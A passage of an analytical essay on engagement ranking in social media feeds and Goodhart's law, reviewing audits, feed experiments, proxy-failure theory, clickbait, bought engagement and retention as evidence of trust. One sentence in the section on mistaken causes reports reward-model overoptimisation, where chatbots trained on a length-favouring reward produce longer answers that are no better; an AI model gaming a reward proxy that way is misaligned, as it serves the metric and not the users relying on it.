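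The algorithm showed people more tweets from their political opponents than chronological order did, 16% of political tweets against 11%. This counts against the common belief that engagement ranking mostly shows people those who agree with them, though seeing opponents' most infuriating tweets is not clearly an improvement. Milli and colleagues caution that engagement ranking had selected about half of their small pool of tweets, so the pool may have contained few civil tweets from the other side. When they broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of less hostile ones, the feed became much less hostile without excluding opponents.

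These results complicate the two-selves model. Earlier research on Facebook had found that ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group, and that ranking by stated preference reduced this. That fits the idea that bias is an impulse people correct on reflection. Political bias seems to work differently, at least in this sample, because people who had time to think about each tweet still asked to hear less from the other side. A feed could therefore match people's considered preferences exactly and still treat their political opponents unfairly.

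The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and each measurement captured the feed at a single moment. Answering questions about 20 tweets in a row is unlike ordinary scrolling, where people skip most posts and may remember only one or two.

### Stated values and X's "For You" feed

Epstein and colleagues studied whether a feed reflects what people care about in life. They asked 715 X users to rate their values on a standard psychological scale of 19 values, including caring, tradition and concern for nature. A browser extension collected each person's "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts they chose, and their algorithmic "For You" feed. The team trained a language model on human judgements to identify the values each post expressed. The researchers could then see which values made a followed account's post more likely to reach the "For You"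 feed.

For each person, the researchers compared how that person ranked the 19 values with the order in which the values appeared in their feeds. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two orders were identical, and −1 that one was the reverse of the other. People's own values had an average correlation of 0.302 with the posts from accounts they followed and −0.150 with what the algorithm amplified. The posts from followed accounts therefore moderately matched what people said they cared about, while the amplified posts ran slightly counter to it.

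X's algorithm amplified posts that expressed obedience to rules, tradition and the security of society. It demoted posts that expressed caring, dependability and concern for everyone's welfare. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041). In a replication, the figure was again negative for Democrats (−0.199) but very slightly positive for Republicans (0.037). The average therefore hides a difference between the parties, and the feed may have suited Republicans reasonably well.

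Epstein and colleagues also asked people which values they thought the algorithm amplified. The answers had a slight positive correlation with people's own values, 0.162 for Republicans and 0.031 for Democrats. Users noticed that the feed suited Republicans better, but both groups overestimated how close it was to their own values. This matters for trust because people can't easily choose to rely less on a feed if they don't notice how far it departs from their values.

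The most likely explanation is that some kinds of engagement reflect people's values less than others. People tended to like and repost things in line with their values, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.25 for likes and 0.28 to 0.41 for reposts. For replies, the correlation was only 0.056 for Republicans and −0.070 for Democrats, presumably because people reply to argue. Since X gave predicted replies far more weight than likes, replies may have influenced the ranking most, even though they were the least related to people's values.

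Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, a news article about the research, reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The paper's figures do not support this as a general claim, because likes and reposts, which made up nearly all of the engagement, were in line with people's values. The evidence on replies is also thin. The researchers recorded 961 labelled acts of engagement by 149 people, so if 6.8% were replies, there were only about 65.

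A post can also clash with a person's values and still be worth reading. Someone who cares about nature might want to know that a government plans to drain a wetland, and someone who ranks tradition low might want to know what traditionalists are campaigning for. Milli and colleagues asked whether users wanted more tweets like this one, which is closer to what a feed is supposed to deliver. Both audits found that the algorithm departs from what people say they want, and because they used different measures, the two results together are more convincing than either alone.

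Researchers have built tools that re-rank a feed by the values a user selects, as in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025). Epstein, who worked on that paper, told 404 Media that this could lead to "value echo chambers", a "very scary and dark reality". The results from Milli and colleagues' re-ranked feed suggest that he is right to worry.

### What happens without engagement ranking

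Showing posts in the order they were written removes any advantage that engagement ranking gives to posts people do not want, but the largest public test of this gave mixed results. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to move some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. Over the following three months, time spent fell by about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Views of content from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram.

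According to George Washington University's summary of the experiment, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), users with the chronological feed also saw more political content on both platforms. On Facebook, they saw less content that was uncivil or contained slurs, but the feed was less reliable. The researchers detected no effect on political attitudes or polarisation.

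The 70% increase is weaker evidence for engagement ranking than it appears. Cunningham and colleagues note that the feeds these users gave up also ranked by quality terms, such as the one that demotes clickbait, and the experiment removed both at once.

Suppose 5% of the posts by accounts a person follows come from untrustworthy sources. Ranking her feed purely by engagement doubles that share to 10%. The company then adds quality terms to the ranking, which lower the share to 3%. If researchers switch her to a chronological feed, the share rises from 3% to 5%, an increase of two thirds. They might conclude that engagement ranking had been protecting her, when it had doubled the share and the quality terms had more than offset the increase.

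Nobody outside Facebook can tell from the published comparison whether something like this happened there. Companies usually leave some quality filters in their chronological feeds too, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret. The 2020 experiment does show that Facebook's complete ranking system kept out more untrustworthy content than chronological order did. That is a good reason not to abolish ranking entirely, but it is only weak evidence about whether predicted engagement caused the difference.

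Twitter's long-running holdout has the same problem. Starting in 2016, the company kept a group of users on a chronological feed. A 2022 paper reported that they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users, and that the rate of "marginally abusive" posts was about 8% higher. If that is the rate per post seen, they still saw roughly a third fewer abusive posts each day because they saw fewer posts overall. The chronological feed would then be worse when measured per post but better when measured by each user's total exposure. On Facebook, by contrast, spending a fifth less time was not nearly enough to offset a 70% rise.

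The older results may also apply poorly to today's feeds. According to *The Missing Link*, an article on how new institutions could improve online reading, only 17% of the content on Facebook and 7% on Instagram now comes from friends or accounts users follow. A chronological feed of followed accounts would therefore remove most of what people see and reorder the rest.

A newer field experiment on X tested the switch in both directions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023, without any help from the company, and 4,965 users completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but had no significant effect on wellbeing. A small benefit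 or harm could easily have gone unnoticed, because wellbeing depends on so much besides X.

The algorithm also changed whose posts people saw. News organisations wrote 27% of the posts in the chronological feed but 11% of those in the algorithmic one, while the share from political activists rose from 22% to 27%. The average post in the algorithmic feed had more than four times as many likes as the average post in the chronological one. People who switched to the algorithm also moved towards more conservative positions on policy and current events, though they did not change which party they identified with. Switching the algorithm off did not produce the reverse effect.

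Gauthier and colleagues attribute this asymmetry partly to the accounts people followed. The algorithm introduced users to conservative activists, some users followed them, and those accounts stayed in their feeds even in chronological order. The two audits both treat the accounts a person follows as a record of deliberate choice, but some of those choices resulted from engagement ranking, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge. Comparing an algorithmic feed with a chronological one may therefore understate the algorithm's effect over several years.

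Besides comparing a company's ranking with no ranking, researchers can test rankings of their own. Gauthier and colleagues describe an experiment in which another team used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in people's X feeds. This changed how people felt about the other party. Milli and colleagues discuss similar work by Tiziano Piccardi and others, and report that pushing hostile posts down did not reduce how much people liked and shared posts. Facebook saw a similar result when it stopped counting angry reactions. Platforms can apparently cut at least some of the content that users say they don't want without losing engagement.

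## What stronger optimisation does to the proxy

In the two-selves model, a user's benefit can rise with engagement and then fall while engagement keeps rising. The same pattern appears in more general models without impulses. Whether it appears depends on why the proxy differs from the goal and how strongly someone optimises the proxy.

### Four ways a proxy comes apart

Manheim and Garrabrant sort the failures into four kinds: regressional (selection on noise), extremal (extreme values), causal (mistaken cause) and adversarial (gaming).

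Selection on noise happens because no proxy is exact. A video might top the week's chart partly because it is good and partly because a celebrity mentioned it. A company that promotes the highest scorers therefore selects for luck as well as quality, and the videos' later figures will usually be lower.

Extreme values cause trouble when a relationship holds only within the usual range. Posts with ten comments may well be better than posts with none, since somebody found something to say about them. But a post with 10,000 comments isn't necessarily better still, because the comments are quite likely an argument. The relationship may always have been curved, and analysts missed this because their data covered only a short stretch of it. Or a different mechanism may take over past a certain point. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than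 it was designed for.

A company can also mistake a correlation for a cause. Suppose people who turn on notifications open an app more often and like it more, probably because they were keener on it to begin with. If the company turns notifications on for everybody, people will open the app more, but there is no reason to expect them to like it more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a version of this for chatbots. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward signal may favour length, and training on it then produces longer answers that are no better.

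Gaming involves other people with aims of their own. For example, people who run a page get comments by asking followers to type "amen" under a photo of a sick child. Manheim and Garrabrant put Campbell's law in this category, along with the story (perhaps only a legend) that people bred cobras because British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead ones.

These failures often occur together, but they need different remedies. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on theoretical problems in designing AI agents, describes selection on noise as the easiest to overcome ("just use Bayes"). It describes extreme values as harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up.

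### Correcting for noise

Using Bayes here means working out what a high score should lead one to expect. Suppose that an item's engagement score E is its value to users, V, plus noise, N, that has nothing to do with value:

E = V + N

Let V and N both follow normal distributions centred on zero, so that an average item scores zero, and let their variances be 1 and 3. Value then accounts for a quarter of the variance in engagement, and the best estimate of an item's value is a quarter of its score:

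expected V = E × 1/(1 + 3)

An item that scores 4 has an expected value of 1, and the other 3 points are, on average, luck. A score of 4 puts the item in roughly the top 2% for engagement, but there is about a one in eight chance that its value is below average.

An item that scores 8 has an expected value of 2, which is disappointing but isn't proxy failure. Higher engagement still predicts higher expected value, and ranking by E gives the best order possible from E alone.

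The correction changes the order only when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose that cooking videos have a noise variance of 1, because few people watch them unless they want to cook. A cooking video that scores 3 has an expected value of 3 × 1/(1 + 1) = 1.5, so it should rank above the item that scored 4. To make this adjustment, the company has to know how noisy each kind of score is, which means measuring value in some other way for at least a sample of items. Manheim and Garrabrant say that selection on noise can't be avoided. This is compatible with the advice to use Bayes, because the correction keeps the company from mistaking noise for value without removing the noise.

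### When a few errors are enormous

Engagement looks heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. Most posts get a handful of likes and a few get millions, often for reasons that have little to do with merit. With normally distributed noise, huge errors would almost never happen.

In an invented example, 100,000 videos have values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Engagement equals value for all but 100 random videos, which go viral and get enormous engagement scores whatever their value.

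| Videos the company promotes | Average value |
|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 0.50 |
| Top 10,000 by engagement | 0.95 |
| Top 1,000 | 0.95 |
| Top 200 | 0.75 |
| Top 100 | 0.50 |

Being more selective helps a great deal at first. Eventually, the company does no better than it would by picking videos at random, even though its proxy was exactly right for 99.9% of them.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove general results of this sort in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure further becomes useless, and strong when it becomes harmful. Which applies depends on the tails of the distributions of the goal and the error (the difference between the measure and the goal). Power laws have the heaviest tails of the distributions listed here.

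| Distribution of value | Distribution of error | As the company becomes more selective |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Average value keeps rising, though the correlation among top items slowly fades |
| Bounded | Exponential | Average value rises, then levels off |
| Bounded | Power law | Average value rises, then falls back to where it began |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail than value has | Engagement becomes an excellent guide to value |
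| Power law | Power law with a heavier tail than value has | Among top items, higher engagement goes with lower value |

The last row seems odd but has a simple explanation. If two videos both clear a very high bar for engagement, the worse one needed more luck to do it. Under a power law, the more luck a video needed, the further it tends to overshoot the bar. Among the videos above the bar, the worse ones therefore tend to have higher scores.

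El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough rule for how selective a company can safely be when value is bounded and error follows a power law. If engagement and value have a correlation of 0.9, the company should not select more narrowly than the top 49% of items. To pick the top 1% safely, it would need a correlation of 0.99995, and a feed that shows somebody 10 posts out of several thousand is even more selective than that. The rule is much too strict for some other distributions. In one calculation where value also followed a power law, the harm began only around the top one in four million.

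So a lot depends on whether very valuable content is as common as very lucky content. It might be in some cases, since a video that teaches a viewer to recognise a stroke could be worth more than a thousand ordinary ones. But engagement would have to reflect that value, and the viewer can only like the video once, however useful it is.

These results all assume that the error is independent of value. Without that assumption, the outcome can be much worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero at every level of value, yet selecting hard enough on the measure makes the expected value of the selected items fall without limit, because the error has the heaviest tails for the worst items. Hoaxes might be a real example, if most get little attention and a few spread very widely. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats the problem formally without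 assuming independence.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suspect that recommenders themselves create heavy-tailed errors by changing the people whose reactions they measure. In their simulation, a recommender estimates a user's true preference, a single number, by proposing values. The user answers whether they would like something higher or lower, but their answers drift towards what they have already consumed, and the company's test underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the recommender, the test score and the user's real satisfaction were strongly correlated, at 0.8. But the version with the highest test score gave the user a satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the version that satisfied the user most.

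The simulation's scoring rule accounts for some of that gap. Satisfaction rises so steeply near the user's true preference that one perfect match would be worth more than the best version's total over 100 rounds. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say the example is suggestive but not compelling evidence. It does show that a high correlation across all versions of a product can reveal very little about the one version a company would choose to launch.

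### What the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also fail without noise if it omits something that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer who cares about several features of the world but can include only some of them in a machine's target. Resources are limited, so past a certain point the machine can increase one feature only by reducing another.

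They prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every feature missing from the target ends up at its lowest possible value. Suppose some omitted feature were still above its minimum. The machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature that is in the target. That would raise the target score, so the machine could not yet have reached the maximum. The omitted features are driven down only because they use resources without raising the score.

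Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a content recommender as their example. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are hard to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in the target, and the recommender maximises their sum. The stages below are invented, but they satisfy the limit on the squares, assuming no quantity can fall below zero.

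| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the target and the total rise together, so anyone who checked then would conclude that the target works. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, the total eventually fell below its starting value whichever pair of features the designer put in the target. Facebook's switch to "meaningful social interactions" was roughly an attempt to measure the second feature as well as the first. In this model, such a switch changes which features lose out but still leaves some unprotected.

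Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also claim that the loss has no limit under certain conditions. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it impossible or undesirable, and at least one feature omitted from the proxy must be able to fall very low.

The philosopher Sven Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the theorem about omitted features but thinks these further conditions are the wrong ones. They are too weak because they guarantee harm only if some omitted feature can fall far enough, which may not be possible in practice. They are also too strong because they exclude any situation with a limit on how bad things can get, and proxies can surely fail in those situations too.

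Neth proposes two replacements:

- Minimal Balance holds if, in the best achievable state, at least one feature that the proxy omits is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then never leads to the best state, although it may still improve on the present one.
- Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every achievable state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing would have.

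Both conditions are easier to apply than the original ones. To use Actual Balance, a company only needs to judge whether losing some unmeasured quality altogether would make its product worse than it is now, no matter how much engagement it gained in return. The company doesn't need to put a number on value.

Neth illustrates the difference with two features, x and y, which might be happiness and beauty. For a product, call x engagement and y accuracy instead, and let the product's value be their sum. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources mean that

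2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

The best achievable product has accuracy and engagement of about 3.32 each, for a total of 6.64. A company that maximises engagement alone ends with accuracy at 0 and engagement at about 4.25, for a total of 4.25. The total falls from 6 if the company started at (3, 3), but rises slightly from 4 if it started at (2, 2). Minimal Balance holds in both cases, but Actual Balance holds only in the first.

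Suppose the company gives up accuracy only when it has to. This table shows the most engagement it can reach at each level of accuracy.

| Accuracy | Highest possible engagement | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

A company that starts at (3, 3) can improve at first without sacrificing anything, because it hasn't used all its resources. For example, it might fix slow-loading pages. After that, it has to give up more and more accuracy for each gain in engagement, and giving up the last full point of accuracy adds only 0.08 to engagement. A company that starts at (2, 2) reaches a total of 6 before it has to give up any accuracy, and then loses most of what it gained. If it compared only the beginning with the end, it would conclude that maximising engagement had worked.

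Whether the proxy fails therefore depends on how good the product already is and on what the company leaves unmeasured. Pushing engagement may improve a poor product, which has less to lose than one that is already fairly accurate. Leaving a feature unmeasured is sometimes harmless. In another of Neth's examples, the measured feature is worth twice as much as the omitted one and takes the same resources to produce, so maximising it is the right thing to do.

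The result also depends on treating value as a sum, which lets extra engagement make up for lost accuracy. NIST describes trustworthiness as only as strong as its weakest characteristics, which rules out that trade-off. If the product's value were the lower of the two numbers, the company that started at (2, 2) would fall from 2 to 0, and maximising engagement would be bad from either starting point.

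Neth stresses that these results concern only the long run. They don't show how soon the harm begins, and outside events may keep a company from reaching the extreme. This limitation matters because no company maximises engagement completely. Neth's remedies include stopping early and changing the proxy, but both require somebody to notice that value is falling while the metric is still rising.

### Creators who chase the number

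On most platforms, outside creators make the content, and they optimise too, in response to the ranking. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who can put effort into quality, which users like, and into gaming tricks such as sensational headlines, which users dislike. Both raise engagement, but tricks take less effort. In the model, the platform shows each user the most engaging item that won't make them leave.

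In a simple version, an item's engagement is quality plus gaming, and the user's benefit is quality minus gaming plus 1, so an item with neither is worth 1 to the user. If gaming takes no effort, each creator adds it until the user is about to leave, because a creator who stopped earlier would lose to a competitor who didn't. Creators can then add more gaming without driving the user away only if they also improve quality.

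| Quality | Gaming | Engagement | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Quality and gaming rise together. The careful investigation has the most lurid headline because its quality makes up for the headline. The items with the most engagement are the best made, so engagement is a sign of quality here, but not of benefit to users, which is zero in every row. If the platform recommended items at random, creators would have no reason to make any effort, but users would get a benefit of 1 from plain, mediocre content.

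Real users differ, and this changes some of the results. With two types of user, Immorlica and colleagues find that engagement ranking can serve users better or worse than random recommendations. It does better in cases where the two types have fairly similar tolerance for tricks. If users are all alike, engagement ranking always produces at least as much engagement as quality ranking. With many very different types, it can produce less, because each creator aims at one small group and has little reason to put much effort into content for so few people.

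Making tricks harder can also lower the quality of what people see. If a unit of gaming takes half as much effort as a unit of quality, the most quality that a creator in the table could produce falls from 1 to a third, because the tricks now use up much of the available effort. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms might therefore improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, as Twitter did, since creators would waste less effort working out how to game them. This argument for transparency is fragile because it assumes that creators will go on using tricks however much effort they take, and the proof covers only the case where all users are alike.

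The model also assumes that users can tell what an item is worth before they consume it, but clickbait usually works because they can't. By the time a reader finds that an article is empty, the click has already been counted, so real users could end up worse off than if they had consumed nothing.

Immorlica and colleagues looked for the link between quality and gaming in a larger set of Twitter survey responses, which Milli and colleagues had collected from 1,730 people. They used the anger that readers saw in a tweet to measure gaming, and its number of likes to measure quality. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.131 in the algorithmic feed and 0.086 in the chronological one. For non-political tweets, it was close to zero in the chronological feed. Likes are a questionable measure of quality because they are themselves a form of engagement, so the data may show only that angry tweets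 get more likes.

### Bought engagement

Creators can buy engagement instead of working on quality or headlines. Researchers at a NATO-accredited centre in Riga test this market regularly. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), they wrote 126 non-political posts and bought likes, comments, shares and views for them on seven platforms between September and November 2025. About 30,000 fake accounts delivered the orders, which included 37,814 likes and 17,553 comments. In a separate test with advertisements, €121 bought 17,442 comments, or about 0.7 cents each.

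The team then checked how much of the fake engagement was still there after four weeks.

| Platform | Remaining in 2024 | Remaining in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 62% | 43% |
| YouTube | 79% | 56% |
| Facebook | 93% | 79% |
| Instagram | 99% | 84% |
| Bluesky | not tested | 100% |

Every platform tested in both years had improved. Removing the fake accounts is not enough. The Russian network VKontakte deleted 96% of them, but about 70% of the fake engagement remained. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that commercial bots still mostly promote cryptocurrency scams and other non-political material, but that political uses are growing each year.

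These figures don't show whether buying engagement wins a post more real readers, which depends on how the platform uses the data. A formula that predicts what one particular viewer will do, like X's, is less exposed to fake engagement than a chart of the most-liked posts, though fake actions that stay in the logs can still distort the data the model learns from. In the noise calculation, bought likes add error that somebody chose to pay for, and the posts that receive them are unlikely to be a random sample.

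### Whether readers trust high counts

Fake likes could also influence people directly, if readers take a high count as a sign that a post is credible. Experiments on whether readers do this have produced conflicting results.

*Exposure to Social Engagement Metrics Increases Vulnerability to Misinformation* (2020) used a game that imitates a news feed and shows a random engagement count beside each article. The counts strongly influenced how players dealt with articles from low-credibility sources. By contrast, Epstein and Pennycook (2022), in *How many others have shared this?*, built a news feed for 628 Americans and found that displaying counts increased the sharing of true news relative to false news. In *The persuasive effects of social cues and source effects on misinformation susceptibility* (2024), participants in one experiment rated false headlines as less reliable with a like count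 (an average of 2.68 with many likes and 2.76 with few) than without one (3.07). The number of likes hardly mattered, so the count itself may have made people more suspicious. A second experiment showed a similar pattern, but it was not statistically significant.

More recently, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, showed 1,000 people 21 political headlines each, with random numbers of likes, shares and comments. The counts had no significant effect in either direction on how accurate people thought the headlines were or how willing they were to share them. Labels from ChatGPT that rated a headline as accurate or inaccurate had a large effect. Hoq and colleagues suggest that the counts may have seemed arbitrary because people saw them outside a real platform and didn't know whose likes they were.

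*How Heuristic Credibility Cues Shape Perceived Credibility on Social Media* (2026), a meta-analysis of many such experiments, estimates that social cues such as likes and shares raise perceived credibility by 0.185 standard deviations. This is a small effect, enough to move an average reader's rating from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. Information about the source raises perceived credibility by 0.407 standard deviations, more than twice as much. The paper suggests that social cues may have a weak effect because people have grown wary of bots and paid reviews. If so, fake engagement has already made real engagement less convincing.

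## Whether returning users are evidence of trust

Clicks and likes can be impulsive, bought or fake, so the main defence of engagement metrics relies on retention. The argument is that a headline may trick someone into one click, but people don't keep coming back for months to a product that disappoints them. A company that aims for long-run return visits will therefore end up serving its users. OpenAI reasons this way when it treats return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

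This argument has real evidence behind it, mostly from experiments that companies ran on their own users.

### Short tests and long tests

Facebook's removal of quality terms and YouTube's demotion of "trashy" videos both support the defence, since the feed with more junk had better numbers at first and the feed with less had better numbers later. But those numbers measured activity and watch time, which a company can also raise by making a product harder to put down. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a case that measured retention itself. In 2012 YouTube switched from maximising clicks alone to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run.

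YouTube had succeeded with watch time, but Fortune (2019) reported that the company was trying to define "quality watch time", partly to answer critics who called the service addictive and socially corrosive. It had not yet decided how the new metric would work.

Cunningham writes that users with engagement-ranked feeds also consistently show much higher long-run retention than users with chronological ones. In a 2018 Facebook test of a partly chronological feed, time spent was 3% lower after 10 days and still falling when the test ended. This complicates the defence, because Milli and colleagues found that Twitter users barely preferred the algorithm's picks to chronological posts, and wanted its political picks less. Either those users misjudged what they wanted, or a feed can bring people back more often without giving them much more of what they want.

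### A bug at Bing

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug in an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, that gave users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads were now good compared with the search results. Bing's executives had set query share and revenue per search as long-term goals, so a team that judged the experiment by such numbers would have kept the bug.

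To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. Queries per session should go down, provided people are finding their answers and not giving up. Sessions per user should go up, because "satisfied users will come more". Bing made sessions per user a key criterion for judging experiments.

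| | Users | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Queries per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bug | 1,000 | 10 | 2.0 | 20,000 |
| Soon after | 1,000 | 10 | 2.2 | 22,000 |
| Once people come less often | 1,000 | 8 | 2.2 | 17,600 |

The claim that satisfied users come back more was a plausible assumption. Bing had some evidence that people remember bad experiences. Three months after another bug gave a group of users what Kohavi and colleagues call a really bad experience, the group had not fully recovered.

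### What Google's users learned about ads

Google found a similar delay in how people respond to ads. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied whether people who see poor ads learn to ignore them. They showed two groups different ads for several months and then showed both groups the same ads, because differences between the ads would themselves affect clicks. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what people had learned.

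To track the learning as it happened, the researchers also compared people who got the new ads every day with a group picked at random each day to get them for that day only. Both groups saw the same kind of ads, but only the first had long experience of them. Across 10 changes to the ad system, people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level.

*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that people became less inclined to click on ads after seeing irrelevant ones or landing on poor pages, and more inclined after seeing good ads and pages. Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and the team says this benefited both users and the business. A short test might well have supported showing more ads.

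This is good evidence that long-run behaviour can reflect quality, but the Google team measured whether people clicked on ads, not whether they came back to Google. *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, describes another experiment, in which a search engine moved 17% of its most prominent ads to the side of the page for some users. Those users then used the search engine less, and the drop took time to appear but lasted. The Stanford piece concludes that the ads had been adding value. That may be right, but it assumes that people use a product more when it serves them better, which is the point in dispute.

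### Habit and self-control

People may also return out of habit, or because they can't stick to a plan to use a product less. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment that tried to measure both. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

To test for habit, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut their use over three weeks. These participants used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a drop of 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using them 12 minutes a day less. Both groups had the same apps, so people return partly because they used the apps before. Allcott and colleagues point out that habit is not always bad for people, since it can reflect something useful they have learned.

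To test for self-control problems, the researchers let some participants set daily time limits for each app. The limits were optional, but 89% of these participants used them, and their app use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. People who were happy with how much they used the apps would have had little reason to pay for it.

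Allcott and colleagues used an economic model to estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of the time participants spent, or an average of 48 minutes a day. The estimate was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%.

These results weaken the case for time spent as evidence of trust more than the case for return visits. If 48 minutes is 31% of the total, the average participant spent about 155 minutes a day on these apps and would have spent about 107 with perfect self-control. Most such people would presumably still open the apps every day, so the number of daily active users would be about the same. The finding about habit matters more for retention, because over 70% of participants often or always checked their phones as soon as they woke up. If that check includes opening Instagram, they count as returning users.

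Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) add in *Digital Addiction* that people seem to pay little attention to how habits form and are only partly aware of their self-control problems. This casts doubt on the two-selves model's assumption that users quit once a visit stops being worth it.

This evidence doesn't show that social media harms its users on balance. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of overuse at about $20 billion a year across the United States, while estimates of the value a single platform provides range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. Cutting down improved an overall measure of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations in the paid group, mostly through better concentration, with no significant effect on happiness, depression or anxiety. The researchers recruited participants through Facebook ads during the first year of the pandemic and guided them through setting their limits,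 so a limit tool on its own would probably do less.

### Staying because everyone else stays

Researchers usually estimate a platform's value by asking how much one person would need to be paid to give it up while everyone else keeps using it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) argue that this method overlooks how a platform can make life worse for people who are not on it. They asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram, with real money attached to some of the choices. Their policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), gives the averages for current users.

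| Who leaves for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student alone | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| The student, and some of the others taking part | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| Everyone taking part at the university | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Suppose the average TikTok user values a campus without TikTok at $0. The last row implies that a campus where everyone uses it, including her, is worth −$24 to her. She needs $55 to quit on her own, so being the only one without it is worth −$79. She is better off staying and will look like a loyal customer, even though she would pay to have the app gone from campus.

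This also suggests that a company could improve retention without improving its product. If a new feature made people feel more left out when they were off the app, so that being the only one without it was worth −$90 to her, she would need to be paid $66 to leave. Users would be harder to lose, although using the app was worth no more than before.

Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed Instagram and TikTok users who wished the platform could be switched off for themselves and their network, and asked why they still used it. Fear of missing out was the main reason for 76% of them on Instagram and 40% on TikTok. For comparison, they also asked students about Maps, an app with no social side, and only 5% would have preferred a world without it. People who keep opening Maps therefore probably do so because it is useful.

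It is hard to say how many users are trapped, because the answers to two questions point in different directions. About 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on having the app on campus, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. Among Instagram users, 46% put a negative value on having it on campus, but 57% said they would prefer a world without it. The questions are not equivalent, since the first was about four weeks without the app on one campus and the second was about a world without it. College students may also feel more social pressure than older users do.

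The case for treating retention as evidence of trust is strongest where people can easily leave. Kohavi and colleagues expected a search engine that got worse to lose customers to competitors, and a Bing user can try Google in seconds. But a student whose friends aren't on a new social network has little reason to switch to it, however good its feed is. An employee whose company has chosen one chatbot for everyone may have no alternative.

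### A patient company can still choose badly

*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) proves with a simple model that maximising engagement can serve users badly even if they have no bad habits and don't feel trapped, and the company cares about the distant future.

At each visit, a platform offers a user two items, and the user picks one of them or does something else. Engagement is how often the user picks an item. There are two kinds of item:

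- Popular items have the same average value to everyone, say 1. Doing something else is worth 0 on average.
- Niche items are worth −1 to most people and a great deal to a few fans. If one user in 2,000 is a fan, the model makes a niche item worth 1,999 to that person, so that the average across all users is zero.

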